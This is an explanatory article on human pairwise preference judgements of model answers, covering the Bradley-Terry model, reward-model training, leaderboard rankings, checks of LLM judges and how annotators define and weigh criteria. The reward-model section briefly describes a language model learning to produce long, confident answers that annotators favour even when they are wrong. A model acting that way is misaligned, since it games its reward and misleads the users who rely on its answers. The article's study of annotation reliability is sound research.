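# Human pairwise preference judgements of model answers: criteria, answer options and reliability

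## What a pairwise preference judgement is and what its labels are used for

A pairwise preference judgement is a person's choice between two answers to the same question. Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, write the answers. The person who compares them, called the annotator, may be a volunteer on a public website, a trained worker or an expert in the subject. AI developers and researchers collect the choices, known as labels, to train models, rank them and check automated judges that stand in for people. *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Arena, a public site that ranks models by such votes, had received more than 10 million comparisons by June 2026.

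### The task

An annotator sees a question, two answers labelled A and B, instructions and a few buttons. The screen doesn't show which model wrote which answer. Under the annotator guidelines in *From Normative Frameworks to Alignment Data* (2026), the letters are also assigned at random for each question, so having preferred A on earlier questions doesn't help an annotator judge the next one.

The instructions usually name criteria, the qualities on which to compare the answers. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) asked 58 annotators, mostly graduate students, to consider helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail, and then to click one button to give an overall verdict, a single choice of the better answer, all things considered. For *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a set of test cases for automated judges, fifteen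 annotators make a separate choice on each criterion, write a reason for each choice and check facts when needed, which takes 12 minutes per example on average. Arena's procedure, described by Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) in *Chatbot Arena*, is the simplest of the three. Visitors type any question they like, read two answers and vote for the one they prefer. The site reveals the models' names only after the vote, and according to Arena's *FAQ*, votes cast with the names showing do not count towards the ranking. Many interfaces also have a neither option, a button for pairs in which no answer is better.

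Suppose the question is how to remove red wine from a wool jumper. Answer A is two sentences long and recommends blotting the stain with a dry cloth, then dabbing it with cool water and a little wool detergent. Answer B is five paragraphs long. It covers fresh and old stains, explains what white vinegar does and says when to take the jumper to a dry cleaner. It also recommends a rinse in hot water, which shrinks wool.

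Answer A is correct, and answer B covers more. An annotator who has ruined a wool jumper in the wash will probably pick A at once, while someone who has never washed wool may well pick B because it seems to be written by a person who knows the subject. The dataset records the question, the two answers and the choice. Unless the project also collects written reasons, it doesn't show whether the annotator noticed the hot water, so someone using the data can't tell a careful label from a careless one.

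### Where the practice came from

Psychologists used paired comparisons to measure attitudes in the 1920s, and in 1952 the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published the model that most analysts of preference labels now use. Paired comparisons reached AI through reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to earn a numerical reward. For many tasks, nobody knows how to write the rule that gives the reward. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) traces the idea of learning the goal from people's comparisons to two groups that proposed it independently in 2011.

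Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, showed that learning from human preferences could work at scale. Their contractors watched pairs of one- to two-second video clips of simulated robots and Atari games, and picked the clip that came closer to the goal. About an hour of these comparisons was enough to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip, a movement that is hard to specify in a handwritten reward rule. The researchers chose comparisons over scores because people found them easier to give in some of the tasks. Chiang and colleagues chose comparisons at Arena for a similar reason. It is difficult to get a large crowd to use the same marking scale, since one person may give a seven where another would give a five.

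Researchers later applied the method to text, first to summaries and then to chatbots, under the name reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The judgements became much harder than in 2017, when contractors needed three to five seconds per pair and only had to know what a backflip looks like.

### The Bradley-Terry model

Different people often give different labels to the same pair, so analysts treat each choice as partly a matter of chance. The Bradley-Terry model makes the probability depend on two numbers:

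P(A preferred) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(sA − sB)))

Here sA and sB are the strengths of the two things compared. Something with a higher strength is more likely to be chosen, and the probability depends only on the difference between the two strengths. If the strengths are equal, each side has a probability of one half. If A's strength is higher by 1, the probability that A is chosen is 73%. It rises to 88% for a difference of 2 and 95% for a difference of 3. Adding the same amount to every strength changes none of these figures, so a strength of 4 means nothing without another strength to compare it with.

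In practice, analysts use the formula to estimate strengths from choices. If 70 of 100 annotators prefer the long answer about the jumper, the estimate of sB − sA is the natural logarithm of 70/30, or about 0.85. This number describes what those annotators chose under those instructions and does not measure whether the answer is right about wool.

*Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) derives the Bradley-Terry formula from one set of assumptions. Every answer has a fixed true value. Each annotator sees that value with a personal bias added and picks the answer that then looks better. The formula follows if the differences between these biases have a logistic distribution, which is a bell-shaped curve. For the jumper, the most important assumption is that the biases scatter evenly around the true value. When most annotators lack the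 same knowledge, their errors no longer cancel and become part of the fitted strength of answer B. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) accordingly treats the model as a local approximation to a complicated process.

Christiano and colleagues assumed that people choose at random in 10% of their responses, because people make mistakes at a fairly constant rate however obvious the right choice is. This correction keeps the predicted probability from rising above 95%.

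### Training a reward model

A reward model takes a question and an answer and returns a score. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes the basic recipe in three steps. Developers first train a language model that can respond to a user's question. They then collect preference labels and fit a reward model to them. Finally, they have the language model write many answers and adjust the model to favour those that the reward model scores highly.

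In this use, the strength s belongs to a single answer, and the reward model's score estimates it. Training adjusts the scores until the Bradley-Terry formula gives high probabilities to the choices that annotators made. The penalty for each pair is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the chosen answer. If the annotator chose B for the jumper, the penalty is 2.13 when the reward model scores A two points above B, and 0.13 when it scores B two points above A. Training therefore raises the score of B, the hot-water answer.

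What this use needs from the labels is a direction for every pair. Sun and colleagues argue that a reward model only has to put answers in the right order, since its job is to pick out the better ones, so the exact size of each gap matters less. A pair that annotators call equal supplies no direction. (Christiano and colleagues entered such pairs as half a vote for each side, and threw out pairs that the annotator could not compare.)

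The labels are also sparse. Sun and colleagues note that each answer typically appears in just one comparison, so there is no second judgement to check the first against. The reward model therefore has to rely on patterns that hold across many pairs. Scattered labelling errors partly cancel out, but an annotator's consistent habits form a pattern the model can learn. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the example of a labeller who rewards a confident tone even when the answer is wrong. If enough annotators prefer answers because they are long and confident, the reward model will learn to score those features highly, and the language model will learn to produce them.

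Training no longer relies on preference labels alone. Lambert lists two other methods, imitation of good example answers and reinforcement learning on tasks whose results a program can check, such as mathematics. Preference training mainly shapes style and other qualities that are hard to measure. Advice on wool does not fit neatly under either preference training or program-checked tasks, because it can be plainly wrong in ways that no simple program will catch.

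### Ranking models

For a ranking, the strength belongs to a whole model and summarises how its answers fare across many questions. Data are also far more plentiful. Sun and colleagues cite an Arena dataset of 1.7 million comparisons among 130 models, in which each model took part in more than 26,000 on average. A single wrong vote hardly matters at that scale, because the ranking depends on the average. Whether that average is correct depends more on the kind of error than on the number of errors.

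Annotator errors that favour one model can reverse a ranking that a larger number of random errors would leave unchanged. For example, if model X writes the better answer to 60% of questions and model Y to the other 40%, and annotators pick the wrong side at random in 20% of votes, X still leads with 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 56% of the votes. If annotators instead make mistakes only in Y's favour, giving it one fifth of the votes X should have won because Y's answers are longer, only 12% of votes are wrong, but X gets 0.6 × 0.8 = 48% and falls behind Y.

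Real gaps are often smaller than the one in this example. IT之家's *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a Chinese news item, reports that Gemini 4 Carbon led the Arena table for the week to 22 November 2026 with 1527 points, followed by Gemini 4 Argon with 1520. On the usual chess scale, where a 400-point lead means odds of ten to one, a seven-point lead means winning about 51% of votes. Kimi K3.1 Pro, in twenty-ninth place with 1482 points, would win about 44% of its votes against the leader. If voters favoured one style of answer by a few percentage points, that could reorder much of such a table.

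### Checking an LLM judge

An LLM judge is a language model that compares or scores answers in place of a person. It costs far less than an annotator. To check whether they can rely on it, developers usually give the same pairs to people and to the judge and count how often their choices match. Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4, then a leading model, agreed with their annotators on 85% of the pairs where both chose one answer over the other, while the annotators agreed with one another on 81%.

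This use is the most demanding because the human label serves as the answer key, so the label on each pair must be correct. If the label for the jumper pair is B, a judge that notices the hot water and rejects B is marked wrong. If one label in five is wrong, a perfect judge would score 80%, and a judge that makes the same mistakes as the annotators could score higher.

Zheng and colleagues also collected some evidence on how firmly annotators held the labels used to assess GPT-4 as a judge. When an annotator's choice differed from GPT-4's, the researchers showed the annotator GPT-4's reasoning. Annotators called it reasonable in 75% of these cases and were willing to change their own choice in 34%. Some of them may have yielded to a fluent argument, but a good share of the disagreements counted against GPT-4 still rested on labels that the annotators would not defend.

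### Reliability and validity

Reliability is the degree to which the same person would repeat a label, or another person would give the same one. Validity is the degree to which the label measures the quality its collectors meant to measure, and a label can be reliable without being valid.

The same person often judges a pair differently the second time. For *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of how chatbots should use what they remember about a user, ten participants judged the same pairs again after three days, without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer both times in 68% of 75 comparisons. Judgements of single answers can vary even more. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, found an annotator who had scored the same exchange, "Hello" and a routine greeting in reply, at 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 on three occasions.

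Low reliability limits validity, because two opposite labels for the same pair cannot both be right. If an annotator with only two options repeats the same choice on 68% of pairs, and errors on the two occasions are independent, the annotator can be right at most 80% of the time, because 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. An annotator who is right only 20% of the time would repeat choices at the same rate, so the repeat rate alone cannot distinguish the two.

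In the jumper example, ten annotators compare the answers, and nine choose B because it is fuller. A week later, the same nine choose B again. They agree with one another and with their own earlier choices, but if the labels were meant to identify advice that is safe to follow, nine of the ten are wrong. Adding a hundred annotators with the same knowledge of laundry would make the wrong result look more reliable.

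Whether B is the wrong label depends on that purpose. If the instructions had asked only which answer covers more ground, B would be the valid choice, despite what it says about hot water. In *Learning When to Trust via Selective Context Preference Optimization* (2026), by contrast, annotators see a reference answer beside the two responses and put correctness first. They consider length and fluency only when the responses are otherwise equal. Under those rules, most of the nine would presumably switch to A.

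Ghafouri and colleagues describe a subtler version of the same failure. An annotator who always reads "helpful" as "informative" will give consistent labels that reflect a real preference, but not for the intended quality. Asking that annotator again will not reveal the misreading. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest other methods, including interviews about how annotators understand the criterion and statistical tests of whether different groups respond to it differently.

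## Writing the criteria: relevance, completeness, coherence and accuracy

When instructions name a criterion without defining it, annotators supply their own definitions. For example, an annotator might take "helpful" to mean "informative". Researchers who write criteria also supply their own definitions when they read each other's undefined terms.

### One name, several qualities

In *Twenty Years of Confusion in Human Evaluation* (2020), Howcroft, Belz and colleagues examined 165 papers from 2000 to 2019 that reported human evaluations of text-generating systems. Across 478 evaluations, researchers had used 204 names for the qualities they tested. Howcroft and colleagues grouped the evaluations by what people had actually judged and counted only 71 distinct qualities. Some names also covered several qualities or mixtures of qualities, with 15 for "fluency", eight for "coherence" and four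 for "accuracy".

Readers of those papers often could not have noticed this, because the researchers gave no definition in 279 of the 478 evaluations, and in 311 they did not report the question that evaluators answered. The survey team also had trouble identifying which quality each evaluation measured. When nine of its members classified the same ten papers, even the five whose answers were closest to everyone else's reached an agreement of only 0.25, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

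Chatbot studies also use criteria inconsistently. *Towards Standard Criteria for human evaluation of Chatbots* (2021) counts more than 27 criteria and finds that nearly half the uses of "fluency" referred to grammar or naturalness. Yang, Feldhus and colleagues (2026), in *What Are We Measuring in NLG?*, analysed 3,334 papers from 2020 to 2025. Software that matches similar spellings kept merging different criteria, such as factual correctness and factual consistency, so they had language models sort the names into a standard list instead. The models saw only the names, so they would probably have sorted "coherence" under coherence even when the original paper used it to mean grammar.

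In *The QCET Taxonomy of Standard Quality Criterion Names and Definitions*, Belz, Mille and Thomson (2025) define 111 standard criteria, all drawn from qualities that researchers already test. They advise going by the question that evaluators answered when it clashes with the criterion's name or definition. In one study, researchers asked whether a native speaker could have produced a sentence and reported the results as "naturalness". A native speaker could ask about an overdrawn bank account, but the question would not be natural in the middle of a recipe. The wording beside the answer buttons therefore matters more than a definition in a handbook that annotators read once.

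Belz and colleagues also supply a pattern for questions that compare texts. Evaluators choose which text has more of a given property, and the question specifies whether to look at form, meaning or both. The wording below adapts that pattern to the four criteria.

| Criterion | Question for the annotator | What the annotator needs |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance | Which answer keeps closer to the question? | The question and both answers |
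| Completeness | Which answer leaves out less of what the user needs? | An idea of what a full answer contains |
| Coherence | Which answer hangs together better from start to finish? | A close reading of each answer |
| Accuracy | Which answer has fewer or less serious false statements? | Subject knowledge, or time to look things up |

### Relevance

An answer is relevant to the extent that its content helps with the question. The annotator reads the question and considers whether the user would miss each passage of each answer if it were removed. This takes little longer than reading the answers, because everything the annotator needs is on the screen. Specialist subjects are an exception, since a layperson reading about tax law may not know which paragraph applies to the user's case.

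For the wool jumper, A wins narrowly because both of its sentences are about how to get the wine out, whereas B also explains what white vinegar does.

An annotator can easily take relevance to mean staying on topic, but a paragraph on how mills spin wool is on topic and doesn't help someone with a stain. Annotators may also count completeness as part of relevance, sometimes because the criterion's wording includes it. *Overview of the Preference Prediction Task at the ELOQUENT 2025 lab* (Mikhailov, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition to build systems that predict human preferences. The competition's annotators judged relevance by answering "Which response better follows the prompt and completes the user's request?" An annotator who focuses on "completes" may well choose B, so the wording alone can reverse the relevance judgement in the jumper example.

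*ragR* (Rehman, Lu and colleagues, 2026) presents a software package for building and testing systems that answer questions from documents. Its human annotation protocol separates relevance from factual correctness. Two annotators rated single answers, not pairs, as fully relevant, partly relevant or not relevant. They were to choose "partly relevant" both for an answer that omitted an important component and for one with a lot of irrelevant material, so someone using the data can't tell which fault a "partly relevant" answer had.

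Relevance may also do little to distinguish between good models. Both of Rehman and colleagues' annotators gave the top relevance rating to all 60 answers about the first two of three documents. All the questions could be answered from the documents, which made the task easier than open conversation. Still, a developer comparing two competent models on ordinary questions can expect many pairs in which both answers stay on topic.

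### Completeness

A complete answer contains what the user needs to act on it or understand the matter. To judge completeness, the annotator has to know what a full answer would include, which isn't shown on the screen. Someone who has never treated a stain, for example, doesn't know this for a question about stain removal.

Comparing two answers helps an annotator notice an omission only when one of the answers covers the missing point. Answer B's mention of old stains shows the annotator that A leaves them out, but an inexperienced annotator would probably not notice if both did. Annotators thus tend to judge the shorter answer against the longer one and do not penalize omissions that the two share.

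In the jumper example, B wins on completeness, and a list of required points makes that verdict easier to defend. Suppose a textile expert decides that a full answer must deal with fresh stains, deal with old stains and say when to use a dry cleaner. A covers one of these points and B covers all three. If the expert adds "use cool water", A gets two out of four and B gets three, because B gets the temperature wrong. B still wins, but by less, because the list now makes the completeness score depend partly on accuracy.

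Such a list takes an expert's time for every question, and what belongs on it depends on the user. Someone who spilled the wine a minute ago needs nothing about old stains, so A may be complete for that person. Belz and colleagues make a similar point about summaries of holiday accommodation. A summary of the highlights is meant to leave out most of the description, so a criterion that counts omissions from the description would be the wrong one.

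Annotators usually judge length instead of completeness, because they can see length without knowing the subject. Calling the criterion "informativeness" does not help much, since according to Belz and colleagues the term can mean either how much information a text contains for its length or whether it gives the right amount for the situation. A would probably win on the first meaning and B on the second.

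### Coherence

An answer is coherent when its points come in a sensible order and the reader can see how each connects to the next. Annotators need no outside knowledge to judge this, but they do have to read both answers to the end. An annotator who skims can catch a spelling mistake but won't notice that a paragraph depends on a step the answer never described.

Coherence is perhaps the least consistently defined of the four criteria. Belz, Mille and Howcroft (2020) collected seven definitions from published studies in *Disentangling the Properties of Human Evaluation Methods*. One team asked whether a poem had a thematic structure, and another whether a question fitted the questions before it. Others meant grammar and fluency, or only that the sentence had a meaning. One definition was partly circular, explaining coherence as concerning coherence and readability. Another defined coherence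 as being comprehensible and relevant to the user's request, which makes it partly a second relevance criterion.

In 2020 Belz and colleagues treated coherence as a property of form and meaning together, while the 2025 taxonomy places it under meaning alone. The difference matters for chatbot answers because they often contain headings and bullet points. If the instructions don't say whether layout counts towards coherence, some annotators will reward it and others will ignore it. Drafters also need to decide which criterion covers contradictions, because the taxonomy lists internal consistency separately and annotators who find a contradiction will want to mark it somewhere.

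Neither jumper answer is more coherent than the other. A gives two steps in the right order, and B moves sensibly from fresh stains to old ones and then to the dry cleaner. B's advice to use a hot rinse is wrong for wool, but it fits with the rest of the answer, so the mistake doesn't make B less coherent.

### Accuracy

An accurate answer makes true statements. The annotator has to pick out the factual claims, check each one and decide how much any error matters. Checking requires knowledge or a search, so accuracy takes the most work of the four criteria to judge properly. It is also the easiest to fake, because an annotator can skip the checking and trust whichever answer sounds more confident.

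Older research is a poor guide to this criterion. Howcroft and colleagues found four meanings of "accuracy", none of which was truth about the world. Three compared the text with the system's input, and the fourth concerned whether a reader could tell what a phrase referred to. Many of the systems in their survey turned data into sentences, so a weather report was accurate if it matched the figures. When a user asks a chatbot about wool, there are no input figures to check the answer against.

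Rehman and colleagues use a modern version of the narrower meaning, called faithfulness. Their annotators checked whether the retrieved documents supported each statement in an answer, and could not search the web or rely on what they knew. This is cheaper and very consistent, with the two annotators agreeing on 95% to 96% of statements. However, a false statement can count as faithful if the documents support it. If a retrieved web page wrongly recommended hot water for wool, the jumper answer that repeated the advice would be rated faithful.

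The 90 answers in the same study contained 383 statements, about four each. An answer of five paragraphs could easily contain 20, so an annotator comparing two such answers on accuracy would have 40 statements to check.

Instructions also have to specify how to combine true and false statements into one judgement of accuracy. Suppose B makes 20 statements, of which only the one about hot water is false, and A makes four, of which one is a harmless slip about the brand of detergent. B is better by share of true statements (95% against 75%), the two tie on number of errors, and A is much better by consequences, since following B ruins the jumper. The question "which answer is more accurate?" permits all three readings. The wording in the table mentions seriousness for this reason, though annotators will still differ about what is serious.

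In the original example, answer A has no errors, so it wins on accuracy however that criterion is read. A also wins on relevance, B wins on completeness, and neither wins on coherence.

### Where the criteria overlap and conflict

Relevance and completeness conflict when an answer adds material. B's passage on old stains makes it more complete for a user whose jumper has an old stain, but less relevant for one whose stain is fresh. Annotators can't tell from the question which user is asking, so they have to guess, and two careful annotators who guess differently will give opposite labels.

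Counting the points covered favours long answers, but each added statement is also another chance to be wrong, so counting errors favours short ones. If a model gets each statement right 95% of the time, and the errors are independent, an answer with four statements has an 81% chance of being free of errors, while an answer with 20 has only a 36% chance.

Coherence can even fall as accuracy rises. Suppose B ended with a warning that heat shrinks wool. The user would have a better chance of saving the jumper, but the answer would contradict itself, so an annotator judging coherence should mark it down.

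Despite such conflicts, scores on different criteria often rise and fall together. Belz and colleagues note that researchers frequently report correlations between 0.93 and 0.99 for criteria that seem to have little in common, such as readability and similarity of meaning, even when evaluators assess them separately. Better systems may be better at everything, or evaluators may form a general impression that influences every answer they give. We can't tell which explanation is right from the correlation alone, so it is not a good reason to drop a criterion. The criteria may conflict on only a few pairs, like the jumper, but the labels for those pairs depend on which criteria are used.

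### What published instructions ask for

*Which Prompts Make The Difference?* (Boubdir, Kim and colleagues, 2023), a study by researchers at the AI company Cohere, includes the rules its annotators used. Annotators first judge whether the answers fulfil the task, which is "the most important rule". If both do, they compare grammar, then whether the text makes sense, and finally creativity, where they may follow personal preference.

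One of their tasks shows how the order works. The model has to write a sentence using "kitchen", "sit" and "table". One answer is "A man sits at a table in a kitchen", and the other is "The kitchen sits at the table". Both use all the words and both are grammatical, so annotators decide by the third rule and prefer the first. But if the first answer had read "A man sit at a table in a kitchen", an annotator applying the rules strictly would have had to prefer the second because of its grammar, which is surely not what the researchers wanted.

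Annotators can avoid that result because the guidelines also require them to choose the answer that follows the rules to the highest extent overall. This requirement makes the outcome more sensible but the instructions less clear, since one annotator can treat the list as a strict order and another can weigh everything together while both follow the text.

The four rules do not mention truth, which is addressed in notes on particular tasks. For reading-comprehension questions, which the guidelines call tricky, the researchers could share reference answers. For questions that ask for an explanation, invented scenarios were acceptable case by case, and unsure annotators were to post the example in the team's chat channel. This approach suits short exercises with a known solution. If the rules were applied unchanged to the jumper, they would probably favour neither answer until the creativity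 rule, since both appear to fulfil the task, and the label would depend on taste. The paper is also slightly inconsistent in naming its criteria, as the main text lists naturalness where the rules have creativity.

Mikhailov and colleagues avoid the problem of order by asking annotators to make a separate choice for each criterion, without considering their verdicts on the others. Their 1,242 comparisons in PRIMEAPE, the set of test cases for automated judges, cover relevance, naturalness, truthfulness, safety and overall quality.

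The questions do not separate all four criteria. Completeness shares a question with relevance, and coherence has none. An annotator who finds an answer muddled must record that under overall quality or under naturalness, where the question is which response is more human-like. Naturalness is a poor measure of coherence because people also write muddled answers. A drafter who wants labels on all four criteria could borrow the format but would have to replace most of the wording.

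### Drafting choices

Ranking the criteria makes labels more predictable. If accuracy comes first, A wins the jumper comparison, and annotators don't have to decide how much useful content would make up for the error about hot water. But a trivial difference on a high-ranked criterion can then outweigh a large difference on a lower one, as in the kitchen example. To make this less likely, instructions can tell annotators to move down the list unless the difference is big enough to affect the user.

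Unranked criteria, such as the six that Zheng and colleagues gave their annotators, make sense when researchers want to find out what people prefer. They are less suitable when the labels are supposed to enforce a standard, because the drafters have left the annotators to decide which criteria matter most, and the annotators will not all decide the same way.

Whether or not the list has an order, it needs rules for the conflicts that the drafters can foresee. For these four criteria, the following would settle most of the trouble with the jumper:

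- Count extra material against an answer only if it gets in the way of what the user asked for.
- Do not count a false statement as covering a point.
- Treat one error that could cause real damage as worse than any number of omissions.

Worked examples settle cases that general definitions don't cover. For task fulfilment, the Cohere guidelines count "sat" as a use of "sit" and fail an answer that splits the required words between sentences. But annotators can also pick up accidental patterns from examples. If the more accurate answer is also the shorter one in every example, some will learn to choose short answers. A good set therefore includes an accurate long answer, an inaccurate short one and at least one pair in which each answer is better on a different criterion.

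The main choice is whether to ask for one verdict per criterion or a single overall verdict. An overall verdict is quicker and captures qualities that nobody thought to list, but it doesn't show the reasons for the preference. Howcroft and colleagues found 50 evaluations in which a single question mixed two to four criteria, and they cite evidence that responses to such questions vary more because people weigh the parts differently.

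Separate verdicts on each criterion show where annotators differ, and analysts can combine them later using whatever ranking of the criteria they choose. But they take longer, and someone must still decide how much each criterion counts. *Argument-Based Comparative Question Answering Evaluation Benchmark* (Nikishina, Anwar and colleagues) splits the assessment of answers that compare two things, such as products, into 15 checks worth 19 points in total. Two of those points are for avoiding invented or false statements, so an answer with serious factual errors could still score 17 if it was tidy, relevant and the right length.

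An overall verdict under ranked criteria is usually the better choice for training a reward model, which needs one preferred answer per pair. Separate labels for each criterion are more useful for checking an LLM judge, because agreement with people on the overall verdict does not carry over to individual criteria. Yang and colleagues found that correlations between LLM judges and people were typically moderately high on overall quality, but near or below 0.4 on coherence and fluency. A judge that picks answer A because it is short gets the same mark on an overall verdict as one that picks it because hot water shrinks wool. If asked only about accuracy, the first judge might well choose B, and a separate human label on accuracy would reveal the mistake.

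## How annotators turn several criteria into one verdict

An annotator who gives an overall verdict has to weigh the criteria against one another, usually without recording how. The accurate answer can lose even when the instructions name accuracy, because the annotator may give accuracy too little weight or not notice that the two answers differ on it.

### Weights and perceived differences

The simplest model of an overall verdict is a weighted sum. For each criterion, the annotator forms an impression d of how much better A is than B, which is negative if B seems better. Each criterion also has a weight w, which stands for how much the annotator cares about it. The lean towards A is then

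D = w₁d₁ + w₂d₂ + … + wₙdₙ

An annotator leans towards A when D is positive and towards B when D is negative. To allow for chance, analysts replace sA − sB with D in the Bradley-Terry formula.

Suppose Maya and Tom both know how to wash wool and see the same differences between the two jumper answers, but care about different things.

| Criterion | Difference (A minus B) | Maya's weight | Tom's weight |
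|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance | +1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Completeness | −3 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Coherence | 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Accuracy | +2 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Weighted sum D | | +0.7 | −1.3 |

Maya chooses A with a probability of 67% and Tom chooses B with a probability of 79%, so they will usually give opposite labels even though they agree on every criterion.

A third annotator, Lena, has the same weights as Maya but doesn't know that hot water shrinks wool. She sees no difference in accuracy, so her sum is 0.1 − 0.6 = −0.5, and she chooses B 62% of the time. Tom and Lena will often give the same label for different reasons. An instruction to put accuracy first might change Tom's choice, but it would not help Lena, who needs to look up how hot water affects wool.

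In this model, a strength on one criterion can always make up for a weakness on another, so the model doesn't fit an annotator who rejects any answer that would ruin the jumper, however good the rest of it is. But the sum can include qualities missing from the instructions, such as length. If length has a difference of −3 and Maya gives it a weight of 0.3, her lean of 0.7 towards A becomes a lean of 0.2 towards B.

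Researchers estimate how much weight people give each quality by measuring how the answers in many pairs differ and finding the weights that best predict people's choices. A low estimate can mean that people don't care about a quality, that they failed to notice it or that the researchers measured it badly. Lena's labels, for instance, would make her look indifferent to accuracy.

### Expert preferences for research reports

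At the Allen Institute for AI, Hwang, Naik and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation*, compared experts' overall preferences with automated scores for particular qualities. The scores came from ScholarQA-CS2, a benchmark for systems that write long, referenced reports in reply to computer science questions. An LLM judge gives each report four scores:

- Answer relevance is the share of paragraphs that directly address the question.
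- Answer recall is the share of required points that the report covers, which is close to completeness.
- Citation precision is the share of citations that support the claims they accompany.
- Citation recall is the share of claims that their citations fully support.

Five experts, four with doctorates and one with a master's degree, read three reports at a time, drawn from six systems. They awarded gold, silver and bronze medals according to their own preference, with ties allowed. Each comparison took 45 to 50 minutes. The researchers split every ranking into its three pairs, so 200 questions produced 600 pairwise judgements. A second expert also ranked each set of reports.

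Answer relevance matched the experts' preferences in 34.5% of pairs, answer recall in 47.3%, and both citation scores in about 42%. The average of all four scores matched most often, at 51.6%, close to the 55.0% of pairs on which two experts agreed.

Because ties count as a third label, random guessing would match about a third of the time, or 36% if one pair in five is a tie. The relevance score was therefore almost useless for predicting which report an expert would prefer. Hwang and colleagues repeated the scoring with six LLM judges, and the match rate for relevance stayed between 24% and 41%.

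Experts may have cared little about relevance, or the automated score may have measured it badly. Two smaller settings help separate these explanations, because the experts also rated each quality directly before they ranked the reports. They marked irrelevant passages, rated coverage on a five-point scale and checked the citations for five to eight claims. In the near-expert setting, four experts each picked five existing questions in or near their field, giving 60 pairs. In the deep-expert setting, all five experts each wrote five questions on topics they knew intimately, giving 75 pairs. The table shows how often the automated scores matched the experts' preferences and their direct ratings.

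| Automated score | Near-expert preference | Near-expert rating | Deep-expert preference | Deep-expert rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer relevance | 31.7% | 43.3% | 22.7% | 54.7% |
| Answer recall | 25.0% | 58.3% | 25.3% | 60.0% |
| Citation precision | 53.3% | 50.0% | 49.3% | 50.7% |
| Citation recall | 43.3% | 63.3% | 49.3% | 53.3% |
| Average of the four | 65.0% | 66.7% | 57.3% | 58.7% |

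The clearest result is that, in the near-expert setting, the automated answer recall score matched experts' coverage ratings on 35 of 60 pairs but their preferences on only 15. So the score captured something that experts recognised as coverage, and they often preferred the report with less of it. Part of the gap may come from ties, which can be common on a five-point scale. But rank correlations that adjust for ties are also higher with coverage ratings than with preferences, at 0.49 versus 0.00 among near-experts, though only 0.21 versus 0.09 among deep experts.

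Most of the other gaps are too small to interpret with so few pairs. An agreement rate of 50% on 60 pairs has a margin of error of about 13 percentage points, and the true margin is wider because the pairs come in linked sets of three. From near-expert to deep-expert ratings, the relevance match rose from 43.3% to 54.7%, and the overall match with preferences fell from 65.0% to 57.3%. Both changes could easily be chance, though Hwang and colleagues take the fall as a sign that LLM judges resemble near-experts more than deep experts. The two settings also used different questions and differed in one of the six systems.

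A follow-up gives better evidence that expertise matters, at least for relevance. Experts reviewed 151 cases in which the LLM judge had disagreed with them. In both settings, they stood by their own answer about 15% to 17% of the time. In the remaining cases, near-experts more often accepted the judge's answer, while deep experts more often called the difference a matter of opinion.

Hwang and colleagues also compared each expert's medals with that expert's own ratings. One expert's preferences followed relevance and coverage most closely, while another's followed citation recall and relevance. The two experts differed in the same way as Maya and Tom, but each expert's profile is based on at most ten questions.

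### Factual errors and confident wording

Some failures lower an answer's overall score far more than others. In *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) collected 900 summaries, product descriptions and how-to answers, most of them from four language models. One group of crowdworkers marked each text for ten kinds of error. A separate group scored the same texts from 1 to 5 for overall quality, using whatever criteria they thought important. The researchers then fitted weights to predict the scores from the errors, and refusing a reasonable request had the largest weight. Factual errors and misstatements of material in the user's request lowered the score much less.

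The crowdworkers saw two texts at a time but scored each one separately, so the weights are only a rough guide to pairwise choices. The weights also depend on the crowdworkers' ability to find errors, which a second experiment put in doubt. In it, Hosking and colleagues gave the models hidden instructions to sound either authoritative or cautious and unsure. Crowdworkers marked the answers for errors, and the researchers carefully checked a subset themselves.

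| Style of answer | Answers with factual errors, according to crowdworkers | According to the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| No style instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Authoritative | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The crowdworkers ranked the three styles in reverse order of accuracy. They marked the cautious answers as wrong most often, even though these contained fewer errors, partly because they were shorter and made fewer claims. In the weighted sum, a confident tone reduces the accuracy difference that the annotator perceives, so even someone who gives accuracy a weight of 0.6 can pick a confident answer that is wrong.

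The researchers checked 300 answers, about 60 in each of five styles, so the exact rates are uncertain. They also knew what they were testing. But the workers missed most of the errors even in answers written without a style instruction, and the small sample can't explain a gap that large.

The instructions asked whether each answer was factually incorrect and told workers to check with Wikipedia or Google, but few can have done so. Workers received £0.60 per pair and earned a median of more than £13 an hour, so a typical pair took less than three minutes. In that time they had to read two answers and look for seven kinds of error in each.

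Overall scores also rose with perceived assertiveness (correlation 0.68). Better answers may sound more confident, but tone probably has some effect of its own, because answers written under the authoritative instruction scored slightly higher than those with no style instruction, and the cautious ones scored lowest.

### The reasons annotators give

Another way to find out which criteria matter to annotators is to ask them. For *A Critical Evaluation of Evaluations for Long-form Question Answering*, Xu, Song and colleagues (2023) hired experts in seven fields, including biology, law and history, to choose between two long answers and write a paragraph explaining each choice. The researchers compared 50 of these explanations with 50 that crowdworkers had written for WebGPT, an earlier OpenAI project on answering questions with web sources.

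Experts brought up factual accuracy 36 times and crowdworkers 20 times. Completeness was the deciding reason 12 times for experts and six times for crowdworkers. Crowdworkers were more likely than experts to choose an answer because it was concise or specific, qualities they could judge without knowing the subject. In both groups, the most common deciding reason was that one answer was easier to understand.

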